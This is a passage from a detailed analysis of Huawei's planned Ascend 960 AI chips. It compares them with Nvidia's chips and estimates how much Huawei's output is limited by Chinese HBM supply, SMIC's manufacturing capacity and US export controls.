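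- The total must matter beside American computing power. China could meet the other three conditions and still fall further behind if American companies add computing power faster.

Thompson wrote of an arms race between two countries and of China's release from American restrictions, and that claim holds only if all four conditions are met. Weaker conditions would be enough if "reshape" meant only that Chinese companies come to depend less on Nvidia. That change was well under way before September, and moderate numbers of a chip somewhat better than the 950DT would advance it.

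## How close would the Ascend 960 come to Nvidia's chips?

The 960DT would come closer to Nvidia's newest chips in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic, so whether it is good enough depends on what a customer needs. On 8-bit arithmetic, it would only match Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Its memory would be slightly faster than that of the B300, the top version of the Blackwell generation, which reached customers in 2025. Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, has nearly nine times the 960DT's arithmetic speed and a little over twice its memory bandwidth.

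### The specifications side by side

Speeds in the table are in PFLOPS.

| Chip | Date | FP8 | FP4 | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2022 | 2 | – | 80 GB | 3.4 TB/s | on sale |
| H200 | 2024 | 2 | – | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | on sale |
| B300 | 2025 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | on sale |
| Rubin | second half of 2026 | 17.5 | 35 | 288 GB | 22 TB/s | Nvidia's specification |
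| Rubin Ultra | 2028 | – | 38 | 256 GB | 31 TB/s | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Ascend 960DT | Q1 2027 | 2 | 4 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s | Huawei's target |
| Ascend 960PR | Q3 2027 | 2 | 8 | 192 GB | 2.4 TB/s | Huawei's target |

The FP4 speeds and the bandwidths of the B300 and later Nvidia chips are the ones Epoch AI uses, and the other Nvidia figures come from Nvidia's specifications. All the speeds are theoretical peaks that no chip sustains in real work, but customers know from experience how fast the H100, H200 and B300 run.

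At FP8, the B300 is 2.25 times as fast as the 960DT (4.5 ÷ 2) and Rubin is 8.75 times as fast (17.5 ÷ 2). At FP4, the B300 is about 3.4 times as fast as the 960DT, and Rubin is still 8.75 times as fast. The H100 has no FP4 mode, so the 960DT could run a 4-bit model up to twice as fast as the H100. The 960DT has a fifth more memory bandwidth than the B300, but Rubin has 2.3 times as much as the 960DT. All three chips have 288 gigabytes of memory.

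With the earlier example's model of 80 billion one-byte parameters, the 960DT would take about 8 milliseconds to write one token for a single user, compared with 10 for the B300 and under 4 for Rubin. To process a 10,000-token prompt, the 960DT would take 0.8 seconds, the same as an H200, compared with about 0.36 for the B300 and 0.09 for Rubin. The 960DT is therefore much more competitive at decode than at prefill or training.

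The 960PR is meant to fill the gap at prefill. With the model compressed to 4-bit numbers, it would process the same prompt in 0.2 seconds, about twice as long as Rubin takes at FP8 and over four times as long as at FP4. It would generate tokens slowly because it has half the memory bandwidth of an H200. Epoch AI compares its predecessor, the 950PR, not to Nvidia's flagship chips but to the RTX Pro 6000, a workstation card that also offers 2 PFLOPS at FP4 and 1.6 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth.

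Chinese buyers will mostly compare the 960DT with the H200, the best Nvidia chip that Washington licenses for China. The 960DT would match the H200 in arithmetic speed and have twice its memory and bandwidth. Its processing score would be about 16,000, below the 21,000 ceiling in the January 2026 rule, but its memory bandwidth would be well above the rule's limit of 6.5 terabytes a second, so exporters could not use the case-by-case route to sell China an American chip with the same specifications. AMD's MI325X, which is also within the rule's limits, does about 30% more arithmetic than the 960DT but has only about 6 terabytes a second of bandwidth. On paper, Huawei's chip is easily competitive with those that Chinese companies can lawfully import.

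Huawei has not published the 960DT's power consumption, which matters most to customers whose sites have a fixed supply of electricity. Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts. If the 960DT draws more than that, it would be less efficient at FP8 than the H100, a chip more than four years older. Nvidia claims that Rubin delivers 5.4 times Blackwell's performance per megawatt.

There is no price for the 960DT either. Epoch AI assumes that the older 950DT costs about $20,000 and the B300 $40,000. At those prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much FP4 arithmetic per dollar, and the two chips provide equal bandwidth per dollar. By the same method, the 960DT would have to cost about $12,000 to match the B300 on arithmetic per dollar, but it could cost $48,000 and still match it on bandwidth per dollar. A company that mainly serves chatbots might therefore find the 960DT good value at a price that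 would be too high for training.

The closest thing to a measurement is a claim about the 950DT. Downing (2026), in *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals*, reports that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, says its M4 model reaches 1,589 tokens a second per chip. MiniMax says this matches rival models on Nvidia's GB300, which combines the B300 with Nvidia's own general-purpose processors. The 950DT has only half the B300's memory bandwidth, so the result is impressive if it holds up.

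However, MiniMax was comparing different models as well as different chips, and a model that reads fewer bytes per token runs faster on any hardware. M4 also moves its KV cache, the stored intermediate results for the text so far, onto solid-state drives to save scarce HBM. The Nvidia results are also hard to compare because they depend heavily on software. Epoch AI cites tests by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, in which a GB300 rack produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one serving program and 9,228 with another, at about the same speed for each user. A fair test would run M4 on both chips with well-tuned software.

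### Where the 17.5-fold gap comes from

Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's lead per chip would grow from roughly 7 times in 2026 to roughly 17.5 times in 2027. The 2026 figure is the B300's 13.5 PFLOPS at FP4 divided by the Ascend 950's 2 PFLOPS. Epoch AI does not show the calculation for the 2027 figure, and two pairs of chips give exactly that ratio at FP4.

One possible comparison, 35 ÷ 2, is Rubin against the Ascend 950, which would have remained Huawei's best chip for most of 2027 under its old timetable. The other, 70 ÷ 4, is Rubin Ultra against the Ascend 960, if Rubin Ultra doubles Rubin's speed. Epoch AI seems somewhat more likely to have used the second, because it mentions Rubin Ultra in the same sentence and elsewhere puts that chip at 9 to 18 times the Ascend 960.

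| Nvidia chip | Ascend chip | FP4 speeds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin | 950 | 35 ÷ 2 | 17.5 |
| Rubin Ultra at twice Rubin's speed | 960DT | 70 ÷ 4 | 17.5 |
| Rubin Ultra at twice Rubin's speed | 960PR | 70 ÷ 8 | 8.8 |
| Rubin | 960DT | 35 ÷ 4 | 8.8 |
| Rubin | 960PR | 35 ÷ 8 | 4.4 |
| Rubin Ultra, slimmer version | 960DT | 38 ÷ 4 | 9.5 |
| Rubin Ultra, slimmer version | 960PR | 38 ÷ 8 | 4.8 |

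Both ways of getting to 17.5 now look out of date as a forecast for 2027. If Huawei keeps to its new schedule, the 960DT will replace the 950DT as its best training chip in the first quarter. Epoch AI cites reports that Rubin Ultra's denser racks have been delayed to 2028 and that Nvidia is considering as little as 192 gigabytes of memory per chip, down from the terabyte first reported, because memory is scarce and expensive. Epoch's central guess for Rubin Ultra is now 38 PFLOPS, with a range from 35 to 70, which would make it barely faster than Rubin at the central figure.

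For most of 2027, the comparison is therefore between Rubin and the 960DT. Rubin would be about 8.8 times as fast at both FP4 and FP8, which is half of Epoch AI's figure. From the third quarter, the 960PR would cut the gap to 4.4 times at FP4, but it is no faster than the 960DT at FP8, so it would not help developers who train at that precision. Developers can use 4-bit numbers more easily in inference than in training, where small rounding errors can build up over many steps.

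Nvidia also advertises a higher FP4 speed of 50 PFLOPS for Rubin in inference, which relies on a technique for skipping some of the work. At that speed, Rubin would be 12.5 times as fast as the 960DT and 6.3 times as fast as the 960PR. Epoch AI uses 35 PFLOPS, which is more cautious and fairer for training.

The higher FP4 target would also shorten Huawei's lag at that precision from four years to less than three. Epoch AI wrote that the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, would be the first Huawei chip to come close to the B200, an earlier Blackwell chip from late 2024 that performs about 9 PFLOPS at FP4. That assessment was based on the 2025 plan, which gave the 970 a speed of 8 PFLOPS. The 960PR would now reach that speed in the third quarter of 2027. At FP8 the lag remains about four years, because the 970's new target of 3.6 PFLOPS is still below the B200's 4.5. By memory bandwidth, the 960DT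 would pass the B300 less than two years after the B300's release.

Somala and Bye's estimate of a four-year lag is therefore right for FP8 arithmetic, which is probably the best single measure for training in 2027, but it overstates the lag for decode.

### More silicon on the same process

Better manufacturing will contribute little to Huawei's next two generations of chips, the Ascend 960 and 970. According to Epoch AI, SMIC makes the logic dies of both the 950 and the 960 on its N+3 process, so the 960 has the same transistor density as the 950. The 970 will probably move to N+4, which is about 20% denser. N+3 and N+4 are both 5–7 nm-class processes. TSMC plans two more process generations by 2029, so it should keep its twofold density lead through 2030.

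SMIC's progress has stalled because it has to print fine patterns with older lithography machines. It does this by exposing the same layer several times with shifted patterns, a method called multipatterning. Each extra exposure adds time, cost and another chance of error. SMIC could print finer patterns with more exposures, but it would make fewer wafers, and each would cost more.

To double performance on an unchanged process, Huawei has to put more silicon into the package, use the silicon better, or both. The Ascend 950 has two logic dies of about 400 square millimetres each. If the 960 uses the same design, doubling the 950's FP8 speed would take about 1,600 square millimetres of logic, in four such dies or two very large ones. This is a rough estimate because Huawei has not published the 960's layout.

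Large dies are expensive because defects are spread fairly evenly across a wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one, and a single defect can ruin the whole die. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of dies work when each measures 137 square millimetres, the size of a Huawei phone chip, but only 12% would work at 800 square millimetres with the same defect density. The same formula gives about 35% at 400 square millimetres, so dies of that size would provide nearly three times as much working silicon per wafer as the 800-square-millimetre dies. These figures are illustrative, not SMIC's actual yields, and designers can save some faulty dies by switching off the damaged part. Still, the effect of die size on yield explains why Huawei went from two dies of about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to two of 400 in the 950.

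Smaller dies shift the difficulty from making the dies to packaging them. Memory also has to grow with logic. The 950DT has four stacks of HBM, and the 960DT's doubled capacity suggests eight, each about 20% faster. ServerNews reports that the 960DT will use HiZQ, Huawei's own alternative to standard HBM. The 950DT has six main parts, two logic dies and four memory stacks, while a 960DT with four dies and eight stacks would have twelve. If each part had a 98% chance of being assembled successfully, 89% of the six-part packages would work but only 78% of the twelve-part ones, and each failure would waste more good silicon. The 98% is an assumption, but losses rise with the number of parts at any realistic figure.

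Nvidia is using the same method with better silicon. Rubin moves the circuits for outside connections onto separate dies to leave more room for arithmetic. According to Epoch AI, TSMC plans to build packages 5.5 times the size of the largest single die in 2026, 9.5 times in 2027 and 14 times in 2028.

Transistor density accounts for only part of Nvidia's lead. Twice the density would explain a factor of two, but Rubin leads the 960DT by a factor of 8.75. The rest has to come from the amount of silicon, the clock speed, the power supply and the design of the arithmetic units. Huawei can improve some of these without a better manufacturing process. For example, Somala and Bye attribute the 960PR's new FP4 targets to an architecture change that gets more low-precision operations out of the same amount of silicon.

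Huawei's longer-term answer to SMIC's limits is LogicFolding, which stacks two or more layers of logic to fit more transistors into the same footprint. It won't affect the 960. Huawei is starting with small phone chips in 2026, and Epoch AI doesn't expect the technique in an Ascend chip until the Ascend 990 in 2030. Large AI chips are much harder to stack, because every layer has to work and the heat is far greater. Nvidia plans to use stacked logic in its Feynman generation in 2028, on a denser process.

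### How a SuperPoD makes up for weaker chips

When many chips share the work on a model, they often need each other's results before they can continue, so slow links leave them idle much of the time. Huawei plans to use links fast enough that many weak chips can do the work of a few strong ones.

Nvidia links only a small group of chips at high speed. Its standard rack holds 72 chips, and in the Blackwell version each can send 900 gigabytes a second. The rack's network is non-blocking, meaning the switches have enough capacity for all 72 chips to send at full speed at once to any other chip in the rack. Outside the rack, the speed drops to about 100 gigabytes a second per chip, so the software has to keep the heaviest communication inside it. Rubin doubles the speed within the rack to 1.8 terabytes a second.

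Huawei's first large system of this kind, the CloudMatrix 384, also had a non-blocking network, but it connected 384 chips across 16 racks at about 400 gigabytes a second per chip. Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes* reports that the system used 6,912 optical modules, or 18 per chip. At that rate, a system of 8,192 chips would need almost 150,000 modules, and probably more, since a bigger flat network needs extra layers of switches.

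For the Atlas 950, Huawei therefore gave up equal speed between all chips and built the network in layers. Epoch AI describes the design as follows:

1. Sixty-four chips share a cabinet, with the shortest and fastest connections between neighbours.
2. Sixteen cabinets form a pod of 1,024 chips.
3. A further layer of switches joins eight pods into a SuperPoD of 8,192 chips.

The full version has 128 cabinets for computing and 32 for communication, and takes up about 1,000 square metres of floor, according to Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure*. It isn't clear that Huawei has delivered the third layer. *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施*, a report by 董 and 白 (2026) for the state news agency Xinhua, gives 1,024 chips as the maximum for the previous generation, which is exactly one pod. This would explain how Huawei could call the 4,096-chip Atlas 960 the largest in the industry,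 despite its earlier plan for 8,192.

UnifiedBus, which connects all the layers, lets a chip address memory in another server as part of one shared pool, so data doesn't have to pass through several network protocols. Huawei claims a delay of 2.1 microseconds, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*. A common protocol makes the system easier to program, but distant chips still take longer to reach than nearby ones.

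The Atlas 960 uses copper for short connections and light for long ones, 杨 (2026) reports in *华为在2026全联接大会发布昇腾960超节点，采用NPO技术* for the Chinese technology site DoNews. Copper is cheap and reliable but carries fast signals only over short distances, so the Hi-ONE optical components take over within a few centimetres of the chip. Their announced power saving of 550 kilowatts is about 134 watts for each of the 4,096 chips.

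Taken as a whole, the SuperPoD is far larger than one Nvidia rack:

| | Rubin rack | Atlas 960 SuperPoD | Huawei ÷ Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 72 | 4,096 | 57 |
| Arithmetic at FP4 | 2.5 EFLOPS | 16 EFLOPS | 6.5 |
| Memory | 21 TB | about 1,000 TB | about 50 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 PB/s | 39 PB/s | 25 |
| Link speed per chip, one direction | 1.8 TB/s | 1.1 TB/s | 0.6 |

Huawei announced the SuperPoD's total arithmetic speed and memory, and the other totals for both systems are calculated from the per-chip figures. A customer would need about 470 Rubin chips, in six or seven racks, to match the SuperPoD's arithmetic speed. But those racks would have only about a quarter of its memory bandwidth, and data moving between them would use the slower outside network.

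Mixture-of-experts models suit the SuperPoD best. These models contain many specialised parts, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Developers can spread the experts over hundreds of chips, so each chip stores fewer and has less to read from memory. According to Forrester, Huawei's software for the CloudMatrix 384 can spread a model over 320 dies, with one expert on each. The chips exchange many messages, but most are tiny, so the bandwidth of each link matters less than how quickly a chip can send and receive each one. The shared memory also helps with long prompts and large numbers of users.

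Nvidia's rack suits work in which chips constantly exchange large blocks of data, such as when developers split the arithmetic of each layer of a model across several chips. A group of 72 chips is often big enough for this. A model with 10 trillion one-byte parameters takes up 10 terabytes, less than half of a Rubin rack's memory, so even models of the size Huawei is targeting could run within one rack. Training needs many Nvidia racks or Huawei SuperPoDs, and developers try to arrange the job so that distant chips exchange data less often.

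A layered network can work well. Google connects 9,216 of its own AI chips in one system where communication speed also depends on a chip's position, although the layout differs from Huawei's. The software has to do more in this kind of network. Epoch AI concludes that Huawei could plausibly narrow the gap in delivered performance this way but lacks results from real workloads to show that it has.

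Huawei does not publish the two measurements that would help most, bisection bandwidth and pairwise bandwidth. Bisection bandwidth is the rate at which one half of the machine can send data to the other half, and pairwise bandwidth is the speed between two particular chips, near or far. Huawei advertises a link speed of 2.2 terabytes a second for the 960DT, counting both directions. This is the rate at which a chip can put data into the shared network and take data out, and a message to a distant chip may then have to queue.

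Each AI chip in the Atlas 960 could send at most about 0.6 terabytes a second over optical links, on average, compared with its total link speed of 1.1. The system has 5,500 optical components that each run at 7.2 terabits a second, or about 1.2 terabytes a second for each chip, but every link needs a component at both ends, which halves that figure. Traffic that crosses several optical links would get less. The optical speed would still be up to six times that of a Blackwell chip outside its rack, so Huawei could have an advantage in jobs that need hundreds or a few thousand closely connected chips.

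Nvidia plans to expand the group of chips it connects with fast links to 576 Rubin Ultra chips in 2028, using copper links within each rack and optical links between racks. Even with the slimmer chip, that system would reach about 22 EFLOPS at FP4, more than an Atlas 960 SuperPoD with seven times as many chips.

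## How many Ascend chips can Huawei make?

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make about 1.5 million Ascend chips that year, with a combined arithmetic speed equal to that of 880,000 H100s. It expected Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips, equal to 23 million H100s. Huawei's total would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, or about 6% at the end of Epoch AI's range most favourable to Huawei.

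HBM is the main limit on Huawei's output. The 960DT does twice the arithmetic of the standard 950DT but also needs twice as much HBM, so releasing it early is less valuable than it looks.

### Foreign parts in earlier Ascends

Huawei built much of its output in 2024 and 2025 from parts that US rules were meant to keep from it. Many of the logic dies came from TSMC. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought roughly $500 million of TSMC's 7-nanometre wafers in 2024 through Sophgo, which Epoch AI describes as a shell company. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that Huawei received more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC. Each 910C contains two, so these dies would be enough for at most about 1.45 million 910Cs. In September 2025, they expected the stock to run out within nine months and SMIC to be able to replace it by then.

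Most of the memory reached China before the controls on HBM took effect. The US announced them on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December, but officials and the press had signalled them for months. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung shipped 11.4 million stacks to China, seven million of them in the final month. Other suppliers brought the total to 13 million. A 910C uses eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips.

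Epoch AI estimates how much of this memory Huawei had left at the start of 2026. Thirteen million stacks of 16 gigabytes hold 208 million gigabytes, and Epoch AI assumes that 80% of that, or 166 million, went to Huawei. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, Huawei made about 300,000 of the older 910Bs, with 64 gigabytes each, and 610,000 910Cs, with 128 each. Those chips hold 97 million gigabytes in total, but Epoch AI also assumes that one package in five fails, so making them would have used 122 million. The remaining 45 million or so would be enough for another 280,000 910Cs at the same failure rate.

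Epoch AI raises that number to 430,000 by assuming that Huawei used smuggled HBM in 2025, which saved enough of its stockpile for another 150,000 chips. This is the weakest part of the estimate, and Epoch AI calls it highly speculative. It rests on allegations about two Samsung distributors, CoAsia and Faraday. Epoch AI treats their unusually high revenue as sales of restricted HBM, divides it by an assumed price of $15 a gigabyte, and assumes 80% of that memory went to Huawei. Patel and colleagues believed this trade had stopped after they exposed it in 2025, but thought there could be other routes.

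Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile by the end of 2026. Patel and colleagues had expected China to run short a year earlier. Huawei will then have to rely on Chinese memory and whatever it can still smuggle in.

### From memory wafers to finished chips

Epoch AI starts its estimate of domestic production with silicon wafers at CXMT and at XMC, a smaller Chinese memory maker, and works forward to finished chips:

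1. It takes SemiAnalysis's estimates of the wafers CXMT starts for HBM each month: 5,000 at the end of 2025, 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 a year later and 100,000 at the end of 2028. It assumes XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT.
2. It treats these numbers as rates that CXMT reaches only at the end of each year, and allows five months for a wafer to become part of a finished chip.
3. It deducts losses from faulty memory dies, failed stacks and failed packages.
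4. It gives Huawei 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, 70% in 2027 and 65% in 2028, plus all of XMC's. The share falls because Cambricon, Alibaba and other designers need memory too.
5. It divides Huawei's memory by the amount in each chip. For 2026 it assumes the smaller version of the 950DT, with 96 gigabytes rather than 144, because CXMT is more likely to manage stacks of eight memory dies than of twelve.
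6. It converts the chips into H100-equivalents by dividing their FP8 speed by the H100's.

Epoch AI found that its two timing assumptions together cut the 2026 estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. At 30,000 wafers a month, CXMT would make 360,000 in a full year. If it raises output steadily, however, only a little over 100,000 wafers become finished chips in 2026, because CXMT started those wafers between August 2025 and July 2026. A faster ramp early in the year would therefore raise the estimate considerably.

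The result is 240,000 chips, which together hold 23 million gigabytes of memory. That implies only about 250 gigabytes of usable memory per wafer, or about ten stacks.

Huawei's other 2026 chips use different memory. The last column follows from Epoch AI's conversion method.

| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | lower-bandwidth memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | about 380,000 |
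| 910C | stockpiled foreign HBM | 430,000 | about 340,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | about 120,000 |
| 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 | about 40,000 |

Epoch AI counts a 910C as about 0.8 of an H100 and a 950 as about half. The older 910C counts for more because it has no FP8 mode, so Epoch compares it with the H100 on 16-bit numbers. Foreign memory therefore accounts for about 43% of Huawei's computing output in 2026.

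Epoch AI's total of 1.5 million is more likely to be too high than too low. Xu said in September that the supply of both 950 chips was small. IDC's first-half count also leaves more than 900,000 chips for the second half, just as Huawei's foreign memory was running out. The total matches what Huawei itself expected to ship, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Epoch AI cites. But this match is limited support, because half of the total, the 750,000 950PRs, also comes from a press report of Huawei's plans.

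The 950PRs may also be slightly slower than Epoch AI assumes. The 950's logic silicon has 36 main arithmetic cores, but Lockwood, whose online notes on the Ascend series draw on Huawei's technical papers, lists 950PRs with 32 or 28 working cores. These versions reach 0.92 and 0.80 PFLOPS at FP8, respectively, rather than 1. Selling chips with some cores switched off lets a manufacturer use dies with defects. If every 950PR were the 28-core version, Huawei's total for 2026 would fall by about 75,000 H100-equivalents.

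### Would an earlier 960DT add computing power?

Suppose Huawei has 28.8 million gigabytes of HBM and uses all of it in one model of chip. That is about a quarter more HBM than Epoch AI expects Huawei to get from Chinese suppliers in 2026.

| Chip | Memory per chip | Chips | Total FP8 speed (PFLOPS) | Total memory bandwidth (PB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950DT, smaller version | 96 GB | 300,000 | 300,000 | 1,200 |
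| 950DT, standard version | 144 GB | 200,000 | 200,000 | 800 |
| 960DT | 288 GB | 100,000 | 200,000 | 960 |

The 960DT is twice as fast as the standard 950DT at FP8 but uses twice the memory, so both chips provide about 7 trillion operations a second per gigabyte. If HBM supply limits production, Huawei could make only half as many 960DTs as 950DTs, and bringing the 960DT forward by three quarters would not increase the total FP8 computing power it can supply.

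Compared with the smaller 950DT, which Epoch AI expects Huawei to ship in 2026, the 960DT would reduce the total by a third and total memory bandwidth by a fifth. Compared with the standard 950DT, it would raise total memory bandwidth by a fifth. The new chip would therefore make better use of scarce memory for decode only if it replaced the standard version.

Huawei could avoid this loss by making a 960DT with less memory, as it did with the 950DT. A 192-gigabyte version with the same speed would match the smaller 950DT in arithmetic per gigabyte and provide 20% more bandwidth per gigabyte. Huawei has announced no such chip, and it would not increase the total arithmetic Huawei could get from a given supply of memory. The total would also stay the same if finished stacks were scarce rather than gigabytes, because the 950DT has four stacks for 1 PFLOPS and the 960DT probably has eight for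 2 PFLOPS.

The 960DT probably doesn't save logic silicon either, since it needs about twice the area for twice the FP8 speed. It could also lose more memory to failed assembly. At the failure rates in the earlier packaging example, the same amount of memory would support about 12% less computing power.

The 960DT needs faster memory as well as more of it. If it has eight stacks, each must deliver 1.2 terabytes a second for the chip to reach the announced 9.6. Nvidia's B300 gets 1 terabyte a second from each of its eight stacks, which come from manufacturers with years more experience than CXMT. Huawei designs its own memory for these chips but, as The Straits Times reports, has said little about how it makes them. For a launch in early 2027, the supply of these faster stacks may be a tighter limit than the total supply of HBM.

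An earlier 960DT would still let customers do the same arithmetic with half as many chips, and so with fewer servers and fewer links between them. If Huawei were short of packages or server parts instead of HBM, doubling each chip's speed would nearly double the computing power Huawei could deliver. Models that read large amounts of memory for each token would also gain from the 960DT's extra bandwidth over the standard 950DT. These gains could matter to individual customers without increasing the total arithmetic available to China.

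### The 960PR uses different memory

The outlook is better for the 960PR, because it probably won't need scarce HBM. Huawei calls the memory in the 950PR, the chip's predecessor, a low-cost kind of HBM, but Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the cheaper memory in phones and laptops. In a purported photograph of the 950PR, the memory modules sit too far from the logic dies to be HBM. CXMT also made plenty of LPDDR but little HBM at the start of 2026, when Huawei was already mass-producing the 950PR.

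Huawei's targets suggest that the 960PR will use the same kind of memory as the 950PR. The 960PR is meant to have 192 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 2.4 terabytes a second, or 12.5 gigabytes a second for each gigabyte of capacity. The 950PR has exactly the same ratio, while the 960DT has 33. This evidence is indirect, since Huawei hasn't described the 960PR's memory.

If the inference is right, Huawei can make 960PRs alongside its HBM chips without taking memory from them. Replacing 750,000 950PRs with the same number of 960PRs would add about 380,000 H100-equivalents at FP8, more than twice what all of Huawei's 950DTs provide in 2026. The replacement would also quadruple the total FP4 speed of these 750,000 chips. But each 960PR probably needs about twice as much logic silicon as a 950PR, so these gains depend on whether SMIC can make enough of it.

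Even if the 960PR did use HBM, its computing speed per gigabyte of HBM would be 50% higher than the 960DT's at FP8 and three times as high at FP4. But its decode is slow, so operators would still need 960DTs or 950DTs to generate answers and would have difficulty using the 960PR to train large models.

Half of Epoch AI's 2026 total consists of a chip that Huawei designed for the part of inference that needs less bandwidth. Patel and colleagues underestimated this option in 2025, when they dismissed LPDDR as unsuitable for leading models and large-scale inference. They predicted that without more foreign HBM, Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascends in 2026.

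### Rising prices and large orders

Chinese AI chipmakers raised prices shortly before Huawei announced its new roadmap, which suggests that the shortage was getting worse. Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026), citing three people familiar with the matter, attributed the increases to the soaring cost of HBM. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT card, up 20% to 50% from two months earlier. A week later, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times put the increase at 60% and said Huawei had told customers that component supply was tight.

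The two reports may use different starting prices or cover different contracts. Bloomberg gave no starting date, and Reuters's range depends on contract terms. A 60% rise to 250,000 yuan would mean an earlier price of about 156,000 yuan. Both numbers are quotes for a chip that Huawei wasn't yet supplying in quantity, so customers may pay a different price.

The 950DT is also much worse value at $37,000 than at the $20,000 Epoch AI assumed. At $20,000, it would provide a little under a third as much FP4 arithmetic per dollar as a $40,000 B300, and the same memory bandwidth per dollar. At $37,000, it would provide less than a sixth as much arithmetic per dollar and about half as much bandwidth. Chinese companies can't legally buy the B300 in China, which helps explain why Huawei can charge so much.

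The older chips became more expensive too. Wallstreetcn's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价* (2026) reports that the 950PR card rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000, and the 910C card from about 90,000 to more than 110,000. If the 950PR contains no true HBM, the price of HBM can't directly explain its increase of a third. But ordinary memory was also scarce, and strong demand would let Huawei charge more whatever its costs. Liang's *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (2026) reported in late August that no 910C chips were left to buy, which fits Epoch AI's view that the stockpile was nearly gone.

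Cambricon raised the price it quotes for its next chip by 20% to 30%, according to Reuters' sources, but the company told a Chinese newspaper that it had published no such increase. Its 690 chip has 196 gigabytes of HBM, according to a brokerage report that Wallstreetcn cites. That is about as much as two of Huawei's smaller 950DTs have, so each 690 that uses Chinese HBM takes memory that could have gone into two Huawei chips.

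Memory is scarce relative to demand. The Chinese model developer DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, The Straits Times reports. If these are the standard version, they need at least 23 million gigabytes of HBM, which is as much as Epoch AI expects Huawei to get from CXMT and XMC for all the chips it finishes in 2026.

### Is Huawei short of logic chips as well?

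Patel and colleagues were much more optimistic about SMIC than about CXMT. They estimated SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They calculated that Huawei could make more than five million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM for all the available logic dies. With only the two million HBM stacks they expected from CXMT that year, it could make 250,000 to 300,000.

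A rough calculation suggests that SMIC has enough capacity to make the logic dies Huawei needs. Epoch AI estimates 1.07 million Ascend 950s, which would require about 2.1 million logic dies. A wafer holds around 140 dies of 400 square millimetres. If 35% of them work, as in the earlier example, Huawei needs fewer than 4,000 wafers a month, or about 6% of SMIC's estimated capacity for 2026. Doubling the silicon in each chip for the 960 would still leave most of that capacity free.

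*华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that the Huawei executive Yu Chengdong was asked on 29 September how the company divides advanced chips between phones and AI. Yu said that China's advanced chipmaking capacity could not keep up with demand, and that Ascend drew on the same capacity as phones. Supply was tight but enough for the phones Huawei was then shipping.

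The two views are compatible if the shortage is in SMIC's newest process. The estimate of 60,000 wafers covers all of SMIC's production at 7 nanometres and below, including older lines and other customers' chips, but the 950 and 960 need the N+3 process. Yields could also be well below 35%. Patel and colleagues suggested that Huawei could make fewer phone chips to free capacity for Ascend. Huawei was still meeting its phone needs in September, so either logic was not the tightest limit on Ascend or Huawei was unwilling to give up phone sales. Beijing's requests during trade talks in 2025 are a further hint that logic was not the tightest limit. According to Patel and colleagues, Chinese officials wanted looser controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography machines or access to TSMC.

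Patel and colleagues also pointed to factories that Huawei was building for itself. Some reports suggested that these factories' combined output could exceed SMIC's in 2026. Huawei had bought more than $9 billion of chipmaking tools, partly to copy them. Yu's remarks a year later suggest that the factories had not yet ended the shortage.

The supply of memory could also be larger than Epoch AI assumes. CXMT was processing more than 250,000 wafers a month for all kinds of memory in September 2025, and Patel and colleagues calculated that it could make tens of millions of HBM stacks a year with less than half of its capacity. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT will use about 9% of its capacity for HBM in 2026 and 20% in 2028. Using 50% would produce several times as much HBM, but CXMT would need equipment to drill and fill the vertical connections through each memory die, and to stack the dies. It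 would also have to give up sales of ordinary memory while prices are high.

The investment bank Morgan Stanley is optimistic about how well Chinese chips work together, not how many SMIC and CXMT can make. In a note quoted by The Straits Times, its analyst Charlie Chan argued that better packaging, optical links and software were narrowing the "effective gap" between Chinese systems and Nvidia's. The bank also expects the Chinese market to reach 646 billion yuan by 2030. That would buy about 2.6 million 950DT cards at September's price, so demand is unlikely to limit Huawei.

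### Output in 2027 and beyond

CXMT's growth in 2027 must make up for the lost stockpile before it can increase Huawei's total output of chips with HBM. Epoch AI's inputs and a steady ramp imply that about 385,000 CXMT wafers would become finished chips that year, more than three times as many as in 2026. If each wafer still provided 250 gigabytes, Huawei would get nearly 80 million gigabytes from CXMT and XMC, enough for about 270,000 960DTs, which would equal roughly 270,000 H100s. The HBM-based Ascends in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate, including those with foreign memory, equal about 500,000 H100s.

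If better yields gave CXMT 50% more usable memory per wafer, the 2027 figure would rise to about 400,000 H100-equivalents, still below the 2026 figure. Putting the memory into 96-gigabyte 950DTs instead would add another 50%, with or without the better yields. Huawei's choice of memory size could therefore affect its 2027 output as much as a large improvement at CXMT. This extrapolation leaves out smuggled HBM and the PR chips, either of which could keep Huawei's total growing.

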